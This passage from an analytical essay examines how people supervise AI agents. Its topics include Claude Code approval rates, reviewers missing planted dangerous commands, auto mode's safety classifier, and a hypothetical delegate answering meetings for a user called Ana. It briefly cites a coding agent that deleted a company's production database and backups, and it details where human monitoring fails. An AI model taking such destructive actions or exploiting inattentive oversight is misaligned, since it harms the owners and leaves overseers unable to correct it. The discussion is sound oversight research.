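Users felt they had less privacy, because the agents tracked their locations and posted them on a web page. Some also came to meetings a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't treat them as late and delay the meeting. This burden is small, but an agent that learned from these arrival times would predict punctuality that its own past actions had partly caused.

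### How people supervise current agents

The most detailed public records of current agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much freedom users give Claude Code and when they step in.

New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. That share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. The two trends are compatible, because someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt. Even experienced users let more than 90% of steps pass without interrupting, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

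The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so in 16.4% of turns, while users interrupted it in 7.1%. According to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, 35% of the agent's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information, and 13% to clarify a vague request. Only some of these questions are about what the user prefers, so their frequency doesn't show how well the agent predicts a person's choices.

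The increase in automatic approval does not necessarily mean that people learn to trust the agent. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 stop using the agent and everyone else stays, the share of automatic approvers rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their habits. Manual approval was also the default setting at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change it.

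### What an approval is worth

In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace manual approval with auto mode as the default for many Claude Code users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the whole plans it presented for approval. Users may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to object to.

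Anthropic also tested how carefully people read the requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a programming study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

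Because users give requests so little attention, a 97% approval rate is weak evidence of how often the agent is right. If users reject only unwanted actions, and notice them as rarely as the testers noticed the dangerous commands, a 3% rejection rate would mean that about 22% of the proposed actions were unwanted. The true share is probably much lower, because most requests are for routine commands, but we can't infer that from the approval rate.

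Inattention also changes when a question is worth asking. Suppose Ana's delegate shows her its proposed reply, and she always approves a right one but rejects a wrong one only 13.6% of the time. Asking adds 1 unit of loss and prevents 13.6% of the expected loss from errors. It is worthwhile only if 20 × (1 − p) × 0.136 is more than 1, so p, the probability that the reply is right, must be below 63%. If she rejects only 5% of wrong replies, asking never reduces her expected loss.

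This is a reason for the delegate to ask less often and in a different form, but it doesn't make it safe to send replies that are only 64% likely to be right. The question "Accept or decline?" requires Ana to choose, while she can tap "approve" on a proposed reply without reading it.

Claude Code's new default, auto mode, uses a classifier to review actions in place of the user. It looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent returns to manual approval. In Anthropic's test, the classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. But the task was to recognise danger, and a classifier of this kind wouldn't stop Ana's delegate from accepting a meeting she didn't want.

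Other coding agents also use rules that have little to do with one person's preferences. According to *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), they typically stop based on the category of tool they are about to use, and a large number of confirmation requests can lead to fatigue.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The sample contains only flagged sessions, so these percentages are not error rates for typical use. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have given the agent different work.

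These figures don't guarantee the same results for any one user. The classifier error rates in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* are averages over test sets drawn partly from the company's own staff. Anthropic states that auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Errors that leave no trace

An interruption shows that a user noticed a problem in time to stop the agent, but some actions are too fast for that. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 agents, found that users can't easily intervene in five of them once a task has started. Six others can respond to events such as a new email without any human involvement during the task.

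A fall in interventions can mean that the agent makes fewer mistakes or that people pay less attention. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, according to a copy of its study on the blog The Greek Courier (2026). The interviews and survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that how closely software practitioners watch an agent depends on how risky the task seems, how much they trust the agent, how much time they have and how tired they are, which makes such a figure hard to interpret.

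*SWE-chat* (2026) collects coding sessions from real users. Besides interruptions, it labels other objections, including corrections, rejections of finished work and reports that a supposed fix had failed. These labels capture errors that people discover later, but still miss any that go unnoticed.

Large samples don't help much in estimating an agent's error rate for one person either. A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each. People in such samples have also chosen to use an agent and decide which tasks to give it. If Ana delegates only her internal meetings, a low error rate on those would be weak evidence of how well the agent handles invitations from clients.

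Researchers can find silent errors by asking people afterward about what an assistant did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the task required. At the end, participants saw a list of the actions the assistant had carried out and marked each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure".

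A delegate could give Ana a similar list every Friday. If she checks every reply on it, she completes the 59 checks needed for a 5% certificate as quickly as if she had audited every reply before it was sent, and she isn't interrupted during the week. But the delegate will already have sent the wrong replies, so the method suits only actions that she can reverse or whose harm she can tolerate.

Ana may also start to mark every reply as fine without reading it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests testing human reviewers with harmless but incorrect proposals, which the system blocks before they can take effect. Ana's list could include an occasional incorrect reply that the delegate never sent. If she marks it as fine, her other marks are poor evidence that the delegate was right.
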